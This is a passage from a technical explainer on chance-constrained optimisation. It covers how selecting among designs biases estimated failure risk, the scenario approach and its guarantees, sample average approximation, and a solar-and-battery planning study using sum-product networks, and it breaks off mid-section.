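Suppose the planner can choose between twenty designs that each fail 8% of the time and twenty more expensive ones that each fail 3% of the time. The limit is 5%. The planner doesn't know the true probabilities, so each design gets a test on 60 samples of its own and passes if it fails at most 3 times. An 8% design passes with probability

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(60, k) × 0.08^k × 0.92^(60−k) ≈ 0.28

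The test therefore catches each unsafe design 72% of the time. It catches all twenty with probability 0.72²⁰, or about 0.1%. Otherwise, at least one unsafe design passes and the optimiser returns one. On average, five or six of the twenty pass.

The test is reasonable for other purposes. It passes 89% of the safe designs, and the designs that pass have an average true risk of about 4.2%, which is within the limit. A planner who picked one of the passing designs at random would get an unsafe one about 24% of the time, but picking the cheapest raises this to 99.9%.

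The estimates are also unbiased before designs are selected by the test. If a design's true failure rate is 8%, its observed failure rate averages 8% over all possible samples, but 3.9% over the samples in which it passes. A planner who sees only the winning design and its test result has no sign that the estimate is too low.

For the same reason, a guarantee about a design fixed in advance does not cover a design that the planner picks after seeing the data. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) draws this distinction for bounds on expected cost. A pointwise bound is reliable for any one decision considered separately, while a uniform bound is reliable for all decisions at once. Only a uniform bound covers the chosen decision. If twenty independent bounds each fail with probability 5%, at least one of them fails with probability 64%,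 and the optimiser is likely to pick a decision whose bound has failed.

The capacity example can also illustrate the selection effect. Suppose a company will open in one of several towns. Demand in each town is exponential with a true mean of 100, and the company has ten past observations of demand from each. It calculates the plug-in capacity for each town as before and opens in the town where that capacity is smallest.

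| Towns compared | Model's violation probability | Median true violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 13.9% |
| 20 | 5% | 22.0% |

With one town, the gap comes entirely from estimation error. The rest of the increase comes from comparing towns that all cost the same to serve and choosing the one whose ten records happened to be lowest.

### Shared data and smooth models

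A planner would normally test all forty designs on the same 60 samples, or compute all their risks from the same fitted model. The errors are then correlated, which weakens the selection effect. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The higher estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always coincide, in which case the average bias disappears.

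If the twenty unsafe designs all fail on the same days, they pass or fail the test together, and the chance that any of them passes is only 28%. Most real cases lie between this and fully independent failures. Suppose cold snaps on 4% of days make all twenty designs fail, and on any other day each design fails independently with probability 1/24. Each design still fails on 8% of days. If all twenty are tested on the same 60 days, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%.

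In a smooth model with few parameters, the errors in the estimated risks of different designs can be almost completely dependent. In the capacity example, the sample average determines the estimated risk of every capacity. When the average is 80 instead of 100, all capacities between 240 and 299 meet the limit under the model but violate it under the true distribution. Comparing a million capacities instead of ten would make no difference, because the same error in the average makes the model underestimate the risk of all of them. The number of designs therefore matters less than the number of ways in which their errors can differ.

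Correlated errors are also harder to notice. A planner who doubts that a capacity of 240 is safe might check slightly larger ones. The model estimates the risk at 4.7% for 245 and 4.4% for 250, which looks consistent, but the true risks are 8.6% and 8.2%. Agreement between neighbouring designs is weak evidence when they all depend on the same estimate.

A simple model can also be accurate almost everywhere but wrong at the point the optimiser chooses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example of a treatment whose dose ranges from 0 to 1. The benefit rises linearly up to a dose near 1, then drops steeply to zero. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin.

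If the benefit peaks at a dose of 0.99, with a value of 1, their formulas give a mean squared error of only 0.0033. The fitted line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the true benefit is zero. The line is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range, but its error, which comes entirely from misspecification, is largest at the dose the optimiser picks.

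### Calibration at the chosen design

A model can be perfectly calibrated over a set of designs and still underestimate the risk of the one the optimiser returns. In the following example, designs with lower true risk cost more.

| Cost | Stated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 5% | 8% |
| 104 | 10% | 6% |
| 108 | 5% | 5% |
| 116 | 2% | 3% |
| 121 | 5% | 2% |
| 130 | 2% | 1% |

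The two designs with a stated risk of 10% have true risks of 14% and 6%, which average 10%. The true risks also average 5% for the three designs with a stated risk of 5%, and 2% for the two with a stated risk of 2%. But an optimiser with a 5% limit returns the design that costs 100, which fails 8% of the time. With a 10% limit it returns a design that fails 14% of the time, and with a 2% limit one that fails 3% of the time. The model understates the chosen design's risk at all three limits because, among designs with the same stated risk, the cheapest is the riskiest.

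A reliability diagram would not reveal this. It groups predictions by stated risk and plots each group's observed failure frequency against its stated risk. For a calibrated model, such as the one in the table, every point lies on the diagonal. But the average for the 5% group includes the safer designs at 108 and 121, which the optimiser does not choose. An analyst would have to group the designs by cost as well to see that the cheap ones fail more often than stated.

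A good validation likelihood is even less informative. It is a single score for how well the whole model predicts new demand, so it doesn't depend on costs or on which design the optimiser returns. As the earlier comparison of two models showed, halving the modelled probability of a shortage may also barely change the score.

The right forecast for a design can depend on how someone chose it. Shepard (2009), in *Second Order Risk*, considers two assets whose returns both have a true standard deviation of 10%. An active manager looks at ten past returns of each and buys the asset with the smaller sample standard deviation. A passive investor always buys the first asset. In repeated simulations, the active manager's forecasts of the standard deviation averaged 8.7%, while the passive investor's had no such bias. In half the trials the two held the same asset and had the same data, yet only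 the active manager needed to correct the forecast upwards.

The planner therefore needs calibration over the designs that the procedure returns for different datasets. If the procedure always returns a design with a stated risk of 5%, the average of V(x(D)) must be 5%, which meets the average promise exactly. The plug-in rule with ten samples fails this test because its average is 7.3%.

### When a model chooses the cases it must predict

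Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study the same problem in protein design in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, and call it feedback covariate shift. An engineer measures the brightness of a random sample of proteins and trains a model to predict brightness from a protein's sequence. An algorithm then uses the model to propose new proteins that should be brighter. The relationship between sequence and brightness stays the same, but the proposed proteins come from a different distribution than the training data. That distribution also depends on the training data, including its errors. The model's accuracy on the training sample is therefore an unreliable guide to its accuracy on the proposals.

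To measure the problem, Fannjiang and colleagues used brightness measurements for all 8,192 variants of a protein that differ at thirteen positions. They trained models on 96, 192 or 384 of the variants and varied how strongly the algorithm favoured high predictions. For each proposal, they computed an interval designed to contain the measured brightness 90% of the time, using a version of conformal prediction that corrects for the shift. The intervals contained the measured brightness at most 92.4% of the time, so they were not much wider than necessary.

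The intervals grew wider as the algorithm favoured high predictions more strongly. With 96 training proteins and a strong preference, many intervals covered the whole range of brightness in the dataset, so they gave almost no useful information about the proposed proteins. In a second set of experiments, on red rather than blue fluorescence, the average prediction kept rising as the preference got stronger, which would have looked like steady progress to an engineer who checked only the predictions. But beyond a moderate preference, the proposals' intervals became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of one of the original proteins.

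The 90% is an average over training sets and proposals, so it is a version of the average promise. Fannjiang and colleagues stress that it does not apply to any one chosen protein. Capacity planning differs in that the data are past demands, not past designs, so the planner has no training distribution of designs. But a planner who checks a model over a grid or a random set of designs faces the same shift, because the optimiser's choice is not typical of that set.

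Thind and colleagues tuned their safety margin on random designs, and it failed in this way at the designs that an optimiser returned. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* to see how researchers estimate the benefits of decisions that they have optimised with a model. Of these papers, 53 used a model to estimate the benefits, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the decision. Many defended the result by citing the model's accuracy, its stability when refitted or its calibration.

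Bastani and colleagues tested these defences in a simulation of refugee resettlement, where an agency assigns people to places so that as many as possible find work. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the models to assign 1,000 others to 43 places. The chance of finding work depended on the person and the place but not on how well they matched. Since every place had a fixed number of spaces, no assignment could change the expected employment rate. When they applied a method from earlier research on real refugees, the models still predicted gains of around 60%.

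Evaluating the decision with a second model, fitted to fresh data, works as a check if both models are unbiased. But models learned from limited data usually include regularisation, which pulls estimates towards simpler patterns to avoid fitting noise. Two models with the same regularisation can make the same mistakes, so the second can repeat the first's underestimate of the risk. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model family contains the true model. They consider the problem most serious with a moderate amount of data, enough to make a model look accurate on average but too little to check the chosen decisions directly.

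These results concern predicted benefits, so the 60% does not estimate how far a chance constraint would be broken. But planners rely on the same diagnostics for estimated risks, and in both cases the diagnostics measure average performance.

### When the effect is small

Considering fewer candidates lowers the chance of accepting an unsafe one. In the example with 60 independent samples per design, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe design is 99.9% with twenty of them, 81% with five, 49% with two and 28% with one. A planner who compares a handful of standard designs is much less likely to make this mistake than one who searches millions of combinations.

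The effect is also small if risk rises steeply as cost falls. Suppose the twenty cheap designs fail 20% of the time instead of 8%. Each then has only a 0.1% chance of passing the test, and the chance that at least one passes is 2%. If risk rises very gently, many unsafe designs pass, but most are only slightly over the limit and do little harm. The designs in between cause trouble because they are risky enough to matter and close enough to the limit to pass by luck.

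How far apart the projects' true values must be to keep disappointment small depends on the size of the estimation errors. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, calculate the average disappointment for three projects whose true values are evenly spaced. When the true values are equal, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. It falls to 0.54 when neighbouring projects differ by one standard deviation, 0.21 when they differ by two and 0.07 when they differ by three. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation, so disappointment falls more slowly with spacing than that figure implied.

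More data makes the estimation errors smaller relative to the gap between a design's true failure rate and the limit. If the planner tests each design that has a true failure rate of 8% on 600 samples and accepts at most 30 failures, a single design passes about 0.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of twenty passes drops to about 5%.

Correcting for selection bias can make an estimate worse when the bias is small. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared ways to estimate the benefit of the winning option in randomised experiments. The uncorrected estimate performed best when the options differed widely. When they were similar, the best method was one that repeatedly split the data, using one part to choose an option and the other to estimate its benefit.

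Finally, selection adds little if the errors are common to all designs, as in the single-town capacity example. The planner there still faces the full estimation error.

### Measured gaps

Shepard provides some of the clearest evidence that optimisation itself causes the gap between forecast and actual risk, because his tests include a control group. From ten years of daily returns on the largest US stocks, he took random sets of 10 to 100 stocks. He estimated how the stocks in each set vary together from a rolling window, whose length in days was 1.5 to 4 times the number of stocks. He then built optimised portfolios and compared their forecast risk with their actual risk. The forecasts were significantly too low in every case. Forecasts for the control group, random portfolios of the same stocks, did not have this bias.

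Shepard derives an approximate correction for Gaussian returns. With N assets and T observations, the true variance of an optimised portfolio is on average about (1 − N/T)^(−2) times its estimated variance. For 50 assets and 100 observations, the true variance is about four times the estimate, and the true standard deviation is about twice the estimate.

Underestimating the standard deviation can violate a chance constraint. Suppose an investor sets aside enough capital to cover losses with probability 95%, which for a Gaussian distribution means 1.645 estimated standard deviations above the expected loss. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, as it is with two observations per asset, the capital covers only 0.82 true standard deviations above the expected loss, and losses exceed it about 20% of the time instead of 5%. With four observations per asset, losses still exceed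 it about 11% of the time. The correction is smaller if a few common factors explain the returns, because N in the formula is then the number of factors rather than assets.

The gap between the estimated and true violation probability is smaller when the optimiser has less freedom. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) describes an algorithm for running a set of generators cheaply without overloading the grid. The algorithm adjusts a single safety parameter until the joint violation probability in the sample exactly equals the limit. In most cases, the average violation probability on new samples was slightly above the limit. The excess may have been small because a single adjustable parameter leaves little room for selection.

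In *Data Valuation from Data-Driven Optimization* (2023), some solutions that treated the available samples as the true distribution exceeded a 5% risk limit on new data, even though the method replaced the chance constraint with a stricter one. All solutions that allowed for errors in the data stayed below 5%. The problem is worse at stricter risk limits. In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) found that designs optimised directly on 1,000 samples fell well short of the required reliability for every risk limit below 1%.

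These last three results combine selection with ordinary estimation error, and none has a control group like Shepard's. Estimation error alone can push the true failure rate far above the target. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) examines structural designs based on estimated material properties. At high reliability targets, the designs failed orders of magnitude more often than the targets allowed. The design problems had exact analytical solutions, so all of the excess came from estimating the material properties.

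## Using sampled scenarios instead of a fitted model

A planner can skip the fitted model and work directly with the records. A scenario is one sampled set of values for all the uncertain quantities, such as the demand and generator failures recorded on one day. The scenario approach drops the chance constraint and looks for the cheapest design that succeeds in every sampled scenario, so the planner doesn't have to choose a family of distributions or estimate the distribution's tail.

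In the capacity example, the cheapest capacity that meets all ten recorded demands is the largest of them, 230. Its true violation probability is exp(−2.3), or 10.0%, slightly worse than the plug-in decision's 9.1%. The advantage of using the samples directly is that the planner can calculate a guarantee in advance, whatever the distribution of demand. The largest of N independent demands is too small for a 5% limit only if all N fall below the level that demand exceeds 5% of the time. This happens with probability 0.95^N, which is 60% for ten samples and first drops below 5% at 59.

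### The scenarios that determine the design

The same reasoning applies with more than one decision variable, but it uses the support scenarios, which are the scenarios whose individual removal would change the solution. In the capacity example, the only support scenario is the day with the largest demand, and the planner could delete the other nine days without changing the chosen capacity. If the planner chooses capacities for two separate towns, the support scenarios are the days with the highest demand in each town, which may be the same day.

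For convex problems (explained below), the number of support scenarios never exceeds the number of decision variables, d. Campi and Garatti illustrate this in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* with points scattered on a plane. The narrowest strip (measured vertically) that contains all the points has three variables, its slope, height and width, and is determined by exactly three points. The smallest disk that contains all the points also has three variables, but two points on opposite sides are sometimes enough to determine it.

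A symmetry argument then bounds the average risk. Take N + 1 scenarios, set one aside at random and compute the design from the other N. The design can fail in that scenario only if it is a support scenario of the full set, and at most d of the N + 1 scenarios are. The violation probability, averaged over datasets, is therefore at most d/(N + 1). For a single capacity and ten samples, this bound is 1/11, or 9.1%, compared with 7.3% for the plug-in rule in the same example.

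### Campi and Garatti's bound

For the confidence promise, Campi and Garatti proved that

Pr_D[V(x(D)) > ε] ≤ Σ (i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. The right-hand side is the probability that an event with probability ε happens fewer than d times in N independent trials. For d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, as in the capacity example.

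Their proof begins with problems that always have exactly d support scenarios:

1. Pick any d of the N scenarios, compute the design from them alone, and call its violation probability a. These d are the support scenarios of the whole problem if the design also succeeds in the other N − d, which happens with probability (1 − a)^(N−d).
2. There are C(N, d) ways to pick the d scenarios, and exactly one of them gives the final design. So C(N, d) times the average of (1 − a)^(N−d) must equal 1.
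3. This holds for every N from d upwards, and only one distribution of a makes that possible: the probability that a is at most t is t^d.
4. The probability that the final design has V above ε is therefore C(N, d) times the integral of (1 − t)^(N−d) × d × t^(d−1) from ε to 1, which equals the sum in the bound.

For these problems the bound is exact, whatever the distribution. Problems with fewer support scenarios, like the disk, can only do better.

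With two decision variables and a limit of 5%, the bound is

0.95^N + N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1)

This bound is about 91% for N = 10, which is almost no guarantee. It is 28% for N = 50 and falls below 5% from N = 93. At N = 50 the average violation probability is at most 2/51, or 3.9%, so the procedure meets the 5% limit on average, even though more than a quarter of datasets may lead to a design that breaks it.

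The table shows how many scenarios the bound requires for β = 5%.

| Risk limit | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 311 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,568 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 15,700 |

The required number of scenarios grows in proportion to 1/ε and roughly in proportion to d, but only slowly as β shrinks. For ten variables and a 5% limit, Campi and Garatti calculate that 581 scenarios are enough for β = 0.00001, less than twice the 311 needed for β = 5%. A simpler rule, which Geng and Xie describe as looser but handy, is N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d). For d = 2, with ε and β both at 5%, it gives 200 scenarios instead of 93.

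### What the bound assumes

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, by Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), uses the same bound to control an aircraft model and a system of water tanks, and stresses that it needs no assumption such as Gaussian or bounded disturbances. But the scenarios must be independent draws from the real distribution, and fifty winter days from ten cold spells may not be independent. If the weather hardly changes within a spell, the planner has closer to ten scenarios, and the two-variable bound rises from 28% to 91%.

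The problem must also be convex, meaning that any mixture of two available designs is also available and succeeds in every scenario where both of them succeed. A planner who can build one gas turbine or two, but not one and a half, has a non-convex problem. The theorem also requires the sampled problem to have a solution, with a fixed rule to break any ties. It covers only the optimal design, so it doesn't apply if the planner stops the solver early and accepts a design that is merely good.

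The bound applies to the design that the optimiser returns after seeing the data, so it needs no separate allowance for the selection effect.

### Choosing from a list

If the planner chooses from a finite list of designs, a simpler bound needs no convexity. It comes from Luedtke and Ahmed (2008), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*. A design that breaks the limit succeeds in all N scenarios with probability below (1 − ε)^N. If the list X contains |X| designs, the probability that any unsafe one gets through is at most

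|X| × (1 − ε)^N

For 100 designs and a limit of 5%, this bound falls below 5% from N = 149. It is 60 with ten scenarios and 7.7 with 50, and a bound above 1 gives no information about a probability. The number of scenarios needed grows slowly with the number of designs. A million designs need 328 scenarios, and 50 independent yes-or-no choices, which make about 10^15 designs, need 735.

The bound covers every design that passes, not just the cheapest, so the planner may stop the solver early. The scenarios must again be independent draws from the real distribution, and the planner must fix the list before looking at it.

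In the earlier example with twenty unsafe designs, at least one almost always passed a test that allowed up to three failures in 60 samples. If the test allows no failures, each unsafe design passes with probability 0.92^60, or 0.7%, and the chance that any of the twenty passes is 13%. However, each safe design then passes only 16% of the time instead of 89%.

### Non-convex problems and the observed solution

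Many planning problems mix whole-number and continuous choices, so neither bound applies directly. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the number of support scenarios has no upper limit, so no value of d makes Campi and Garatti's formula valid. It also derives usable bounds for some non-convex problems, including problems with whole-number variables, but these bounds require more scenarios.

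A later line of work counts the scenarios that turned out to matter and judges the risk afterwards. Geng and Xie set out Campi and Garatti's "wait-and-judge" theorem for convex problems. Suppose the solution has k support scenarios, and that these alone would reproduce it. Let t be the only number between 0 and 1 that solves

(β/(N + 1)) × Σ (i = k to N) C(i, k) × t^(i−k) = C(N, k) × t^(N−k)

Then V(x) is at most 1 − t with confidence 1 − β. For a design with ten variables, 50 scenarios and β = 5%, the bound calculated in advance guarantees a violation probability of at most 29%. If only two scenarios determine the design, the guarantee improves to about 16.5%. That is still far above a 5% limit on the violation probability, and Geng and Xie point out that a planner with no more data may be unable to reach the required limit. The guarantee is also weaker than the advance bound for a problem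 known to be small, since a planner who knew from the start that d = 2 could have guaranteed about 9%.

*Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for convex problems, computes both lower and upper bounds on the risk. If the support scenarios alone would not reproduce the solution, only the upper bound is valid.

In non-convex problems, it is harder to count the scenarios that a design depends on. Suppose a utility can build a plant at either of two sites, and a flood in one scenario rules out the cheaper site. The utility builds at the other site, which the flood doesn't affect, but it would have chosen the cheaper one without the flood. If two scenarios contain such a flood, deleting either one leaves the design unchanged, but deleting both changes it. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) therefore measures a solution's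 complexity by the size of its smallest support list, a set of scenarios that is enough on its own to produce the same design. The higher the complexity, the weaker the bound on risk. As in the flood example, the list may include scenarios that the design withstands by a wide margin, so the planner can't find it just by looking for the scenarios that the design barely withstands.

### Letting some scenarios fail

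If a design must succeed in every sampled scenario, more samples make it more expensive. In the capacity example, the required capacity averages 466 units with 59 sampled demands and 749 with 1,000, although 300 units would be enough to meet the chance constraint.

Sample average approximation avoids this by letting the design fail in up to a chosen fraction γ of the scenarios, called the sample limit. The scenario approach is the special case γ = 0. The obvious choice is γ = ε, and Pagnoncelli, Ahmed and Shapiro (2008) prove in *Computational study of a chance constrained portfolio selection problem* that the result converges to the right answer as the number of scenarios grows without bound. Their main condition is that there are designs arbitrarily close to an optimal one with risk strictly below ε.

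With finite data, setting γ = ε often gives a design that breaks the true constraint. If the true optimum fails with probability exactly ε, then in about half of all datasets it fails in at most εN of the N samples and so passes. In a continuous problem, a design with a slightly better objective value almost always passes in those datasets too, and it must be unsafe because it beats the best safe design. This alone makes the chance of an unsafe result about one half, and other unsafe designs that pass by luck raise it further.

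For a single capacity, the probability of breaking the limit can be calculated exactly. If the planner tolerates k failures, the capacity is the (k + 1)th largest demand. The probability that this capacity breaks the limit equals the probability that an event of probability ε happens at most k times in N trials.

| Scenarios | Failures tolerated | Chance of breaking the 5% limit | Average capacity |
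|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 466 |
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 519 |
| 100 | 1 | 4% | 419 |
| 100 | 5 | 62% | 290 |
| 1,000 | 0 | almost 0% | 749 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 4% | 326 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 54% | 299 |

When γ = ε, going from 100 to 1,000 scenarios barely lowers the chance that the decision breaks the true limit, although it typically breaks it by less. Setting γ below ε fixes the problem, and the gap between them can shrink as the number of scenarios grows. With 100 scenarios γ can be 1%, and with 1,000 it can be 3.8%.

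Luedtke and Ahmed tested the sampled-scenario approach on a transport problem with 40 suppliers and 50 customers, in which all the random customer demands had to be met together with probability at least 95%. They counted a design as safe only if a test on 250,000 fresh samples showed with 99.9% confidence that it met this requirement. They varied γ, the share of sampled scenarios in which a design was allowed to miss some demand. With γ at or near 5%, no design was safe, even with large samples. With γ = 3.6%, none of ten runs with 5,000 scenarios gave a safe design, but eight of ten runs with 10,000 did. With γ = 3% and 7,500 scenarios, all ten did.

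Their other test had a finite list of designs, and γ = ε worked with enough scenarios. The task was to choose the cheapest subset of 1,000 items that would cover 200 uncertain requirements. The best design they found had a true risk of about 4.1%, clearly below the 5% limit, so enough scenarios could show the difference between it and cheaper, unsafe designs. Only two of ten runs gave a safe design with 1,000 scenarios, but all ten did with 7,500.

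General guarantees for γ > 0 require many more scenarios than the scenario approach does. For a finite list, a bound by Luedtke and Ahmed asks for

N ≥ ln(|X|/β) / (2(ε − γ)²)

For 100 designs, a 5% limit and γ = 2.5%, this requires 6,081 scenarios instead of 149. They consider such numbers very conservative. In their experiments, they tried several values of γ and N and then tested each design.

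*Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) shows that the guarantee weakens when the optimiser also chooses which scenarios to ignore. Suppose a convex problem has two variables and 200 scenarios, and the final design fails in three of them. If the optimiser picked those three to save as much money as possible, the standard bound on the chance that the design's true failure probability exceeds 5% is 10.6%. If the planner instead computed the design from a random subset and then found three failures among the rest, Cannon's bound is 2.6%. The standard bound includes an extra factor, here 4, because the optimiser is free to choose which scenarios to discard.

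### Fitted model or scenarios on the same data

A fair comparison requires the same guarantee from both methods. Suppose the planner wants a capacity that keeps the true risk within 5% for at least 95% of datasets. Without assuming a family of distributions, the planner uses the rule in the table above and allows as many failures as the guarantee permits. A planner who knows that demand is exponential can instead multiply the sample average by a factor larger than ln 20. The sum of exponential demands has a known distribution, so the planner can choose a factor that is too small for exactly 5% of datasets. With ten samples, that factor is 5.52.

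| Samples | Average capacity, no family assumed | Average capacity, exponential family known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no guarantee possible | 552 |
| 59 | 466 | 376 |
| 100 | 419 | 356 |
| 1,000 | 326 | 316 |

Knowing the correct distribution family helps most when data are scarce, and by 1,000 samples it saves only about 3%. It also helps more when the limit on violations is stricter. At a 0.1% limit, scenarios alone need 2,995 records before they support any guarantee. A planner who knows that demand is exponential can give one with ten records, although the capacity then averages 1,273 when 691 would be enough. This planner needs fewer records because ordinary demands can be used to estimate the tail, even if no scenario has reached it.

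That extrapolation is only as accurate as the assumed distribution family. With the heavy-tailed demand from earlier and 1,000 records, the larger factor barely helps a planner who fits an exponential model. At a 0.1% limit, the true risk is still 1.0%. The calculated confidence is nevertheless 95%, and the planner can't see the error from the fitted model's output. The guarantees based on counting scenarios hold for both the heavy-tailed and the exponential distributions.

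In problems with many variables, the number of scenarios needed depends heavily on the problem's structure. The transport problem has 2,000 variables, one for each pair of supplier and customer, so the convex bound would require over 40,000 scenarios. But only the largest sampled demand of each customer affects the solution, so there are at most 50 support scenarios. Geng and Xie note that such a limit can replace the number of variables in the bound, which lowers the requirement to about 1,240 scenarios. In Luedtke and Ahmed's experiments with γ = 0, eight or nine of ten runs with 1,000 scenarios gave safe designs, and all ten did with 1,500.

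Setting γ = 0 added little cost in those experiments. Its cheapest safe design cost about 0.4% to 0.6% more than the best designs from γ > 0 when demand varied little, and 0.9% to 1.6% more when it varied a lot. In the covering problem, the best cost was 420 with γ = 0 and 414 with γ > 0. The savings from γ > 0 came from samples of several thousand scenarios, which a planner with 50 records doesn't have.

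The scenario approach has an advantage in computing time. It keeps a convex problem convex however many scenarios the planner adds. Sample average approximation needs a yes-or-no variable for each scenario to record whether the design may fail in it, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer program. The transport problem took Luedtke and Ahmed up to 30 minutes with 10,000 scenarios and a 5% sample limit, though usually under four minutes with 5,000. The covering problem always took less than ten seconds. For a fitted model, the time depends on how the planner encodes it for the solver.

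*Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Cordiano, Jafarian and De Schutter, 2025) proposes dividing the possible values of the uncertain quantities into K regions, estimating the probability of each region from the data, and requiring the design to succeed throughout enough of them. The solver's work then depends on K instead of the number of samples. The number of samples needed no longer depends on the number of decision variables, but it can still be large. With 20 regions, β = 5% and a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points for errors in the estimated probabilities, the paper's formula requires about 13,500 samples.

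### Scenarios drawn from a fitted model

Planners often combine the two routes by fitting a model to a few records and then drawing thousands of artificial scenarios from it. The bounds above apply to these scenarios, but they now concern the model's violation probability:

Pr_draws[V_M(x) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − β

The probability here is over the simulated scenarios, with the original records held fixed. For this reason, Lam and Li (2019), in *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data*, distinguish the number of records from the number of simulated scenarios. A computer can generate any number of scenarios, but they add no information about the real distribution.

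Drawing more scenarios from the fitted model can even make the design riskier. The planner whose ten demands average 80 fits an exponential model with that mean. If the planner draws 59 scenarios from it and tolerates no failures, the capacity averages 373, where the true risk is 2.4%. With 1,000 scenarios and 38 failures tolerated, it averages 261, where the true risk is 7.4%. As the number of scenarios grows further and the share of failures allowed approaches 5%, the capacity approaches the plug-in decision of 240, where the true risk is 9.1%. In each case the planner can say with about 95% confidence that the risk under the model is at most 5%. The 59-scenario design is safer only because its larger sampling error requires a larger margin, which happens to also cover the error in the fitted mean.

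If a planner keeps γ = 0 and draws more scenarios from this model, the capacity will keep growing, because an exponential distribution has no upper limit. This growth provides an accidental safety margin, which some models lack. In the earlier example, some 20-day records showed a demand of 100 every day, although demand is really 200 on one day in ten. A model that reproduces the frequencies in such a record always gives a demand of 100, so even a million scenarios drawn from it lead to a capacity of 100.

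Lam and Li require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a set compatible with the data. They find that drawing the scenarios from a more spread-out distribution than the best-fitting one can help.

Resampling real records has the same limitation. Zieglmeier and colleagues build each scenario by drawing, with equal probability, from a stored buffer of past prediction errors. Once the buffer is fixed, independent draws from it follow its distribution, not the distribution of future errors. If the buffer holds 20 errors, a thousand scenarios drawn from it will never contain a single-step error larger than the largest of those 20.

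## A case from power planning with models trained on different amounts of data

A planner can build a fitted model into the optimisation problem instead of drawing scenarios from it, so that the solver uses the model's probabilities directly. Cuadrado and colleagues took this approach in a study published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They trained models on five different amounts of simulated data and checked the resulting designs against a reference estimate of the true risk.

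The task is to find the cheapest combination of solar panels and batteries that meets a day's demand with probability at least 95%. A design is adequate on a given day if any shortfall stays within a set tolerance, so its adequacy probability is one minus its violation probability. The cost in the experiments includes investment but not operation.

The data come from a simulator that takes as input a design and one day's conditions, such as sunshine, temperature and electricity demand. The design includes the two capacities, the type of inverter and the rule for operating the battery. The simulator calculates the balance of supply and demand through the day and labels the result adequate or inadequate. The full dataset has 45,000 of these labelled results, called realisations in the study.

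In ordinary scenario-based planning, every extra scenario adds variables and constraints to the optimisation problem. Němeček and Marecek, two members of the group, add in *Optimization under Uncertainty via Tractable Probabilistic Models* that when many quantities are uncertain, useful precision may take more samples than is practical. When a probability model is built into the optimisation problem, the problem's size depends on the model and not on the number of samples. Cuadrado and colleagues argue that more training data then improves accuracy without adding to the solver's work, though they warn that a large model can still be slow to solve.

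### How a sum-product network gives a failure probability

*Sum-product networks* (París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez, 2020) describes an SPN as a graph with three kinds of node. A leaf holds the distribution of a single variable, such as temperature. A product node multiplies distributions over separate sets of variables, which treats those sets as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables, with weights that add up to 1. A computer finds the probability of any combination of values by working up from the leaves to the top node, in time proportional to the number of links.

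To ignore a variable, the computer sets its leaves to 1, because the probabilities of all its values add up to 1. This makes it easy to average over the weather. Computing a conditional probability takes two upward passes and one division.

A very small SPN shows the calculation. It has one sum node with two equally weighted components, which might correspond to two clusters of similar simulated days. Each component multiplies a leaf for the design, a leaf for the weather and a leaf for adequacy. At some design x, the design leaves have densities of 1.0 and 0.9, and the adequacy leaves give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80. With the weather leaves set to 1 and y = 1 standing for an adequate day,

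SPN(x) = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

SPN(x, y = 1) = 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.855

The second number divided by the first is 0.90, so the model's violation probability is 10% and the design breaks a 5% limit. In general, the chance constraint becomes

SPN(x, y = 1) / SPN(x) ≥ 1 − ε

The denominator is the density of design x in the training data. It appears only because the network learns designs, weather and adequacy together. A planner who knows how the simulator drew its designs can use the known density instead.

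An exact calculation can still give the wrong answer if the network is too coarse. The software that Cuadrado and colleagues used builds a network by clustering similar records and splitting the variables into roughly independent groups. Within one component of the small network above, adequacy doesn't depend on the design. Suppose a component covers solar capacities from 10 to 20 megawatts evenly, and true adequacy rises steadily from 90% to 100% across that range. The component stores only the average, 95%. If no other component contributes there, every design in the range passes a 5% limit on failures, and the optimiser picks 10 megawatts, which fails on 10% of days. With more data, the software can divide the cluster and reduce this error.

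### Two ways to simplify the network for a solver

A mixed-integer linear solver can't multiply variables together, so the encoding works with logarithms. A product node then becomes an addition. A sum node becomes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is not linear, and this introduces the encoding error.

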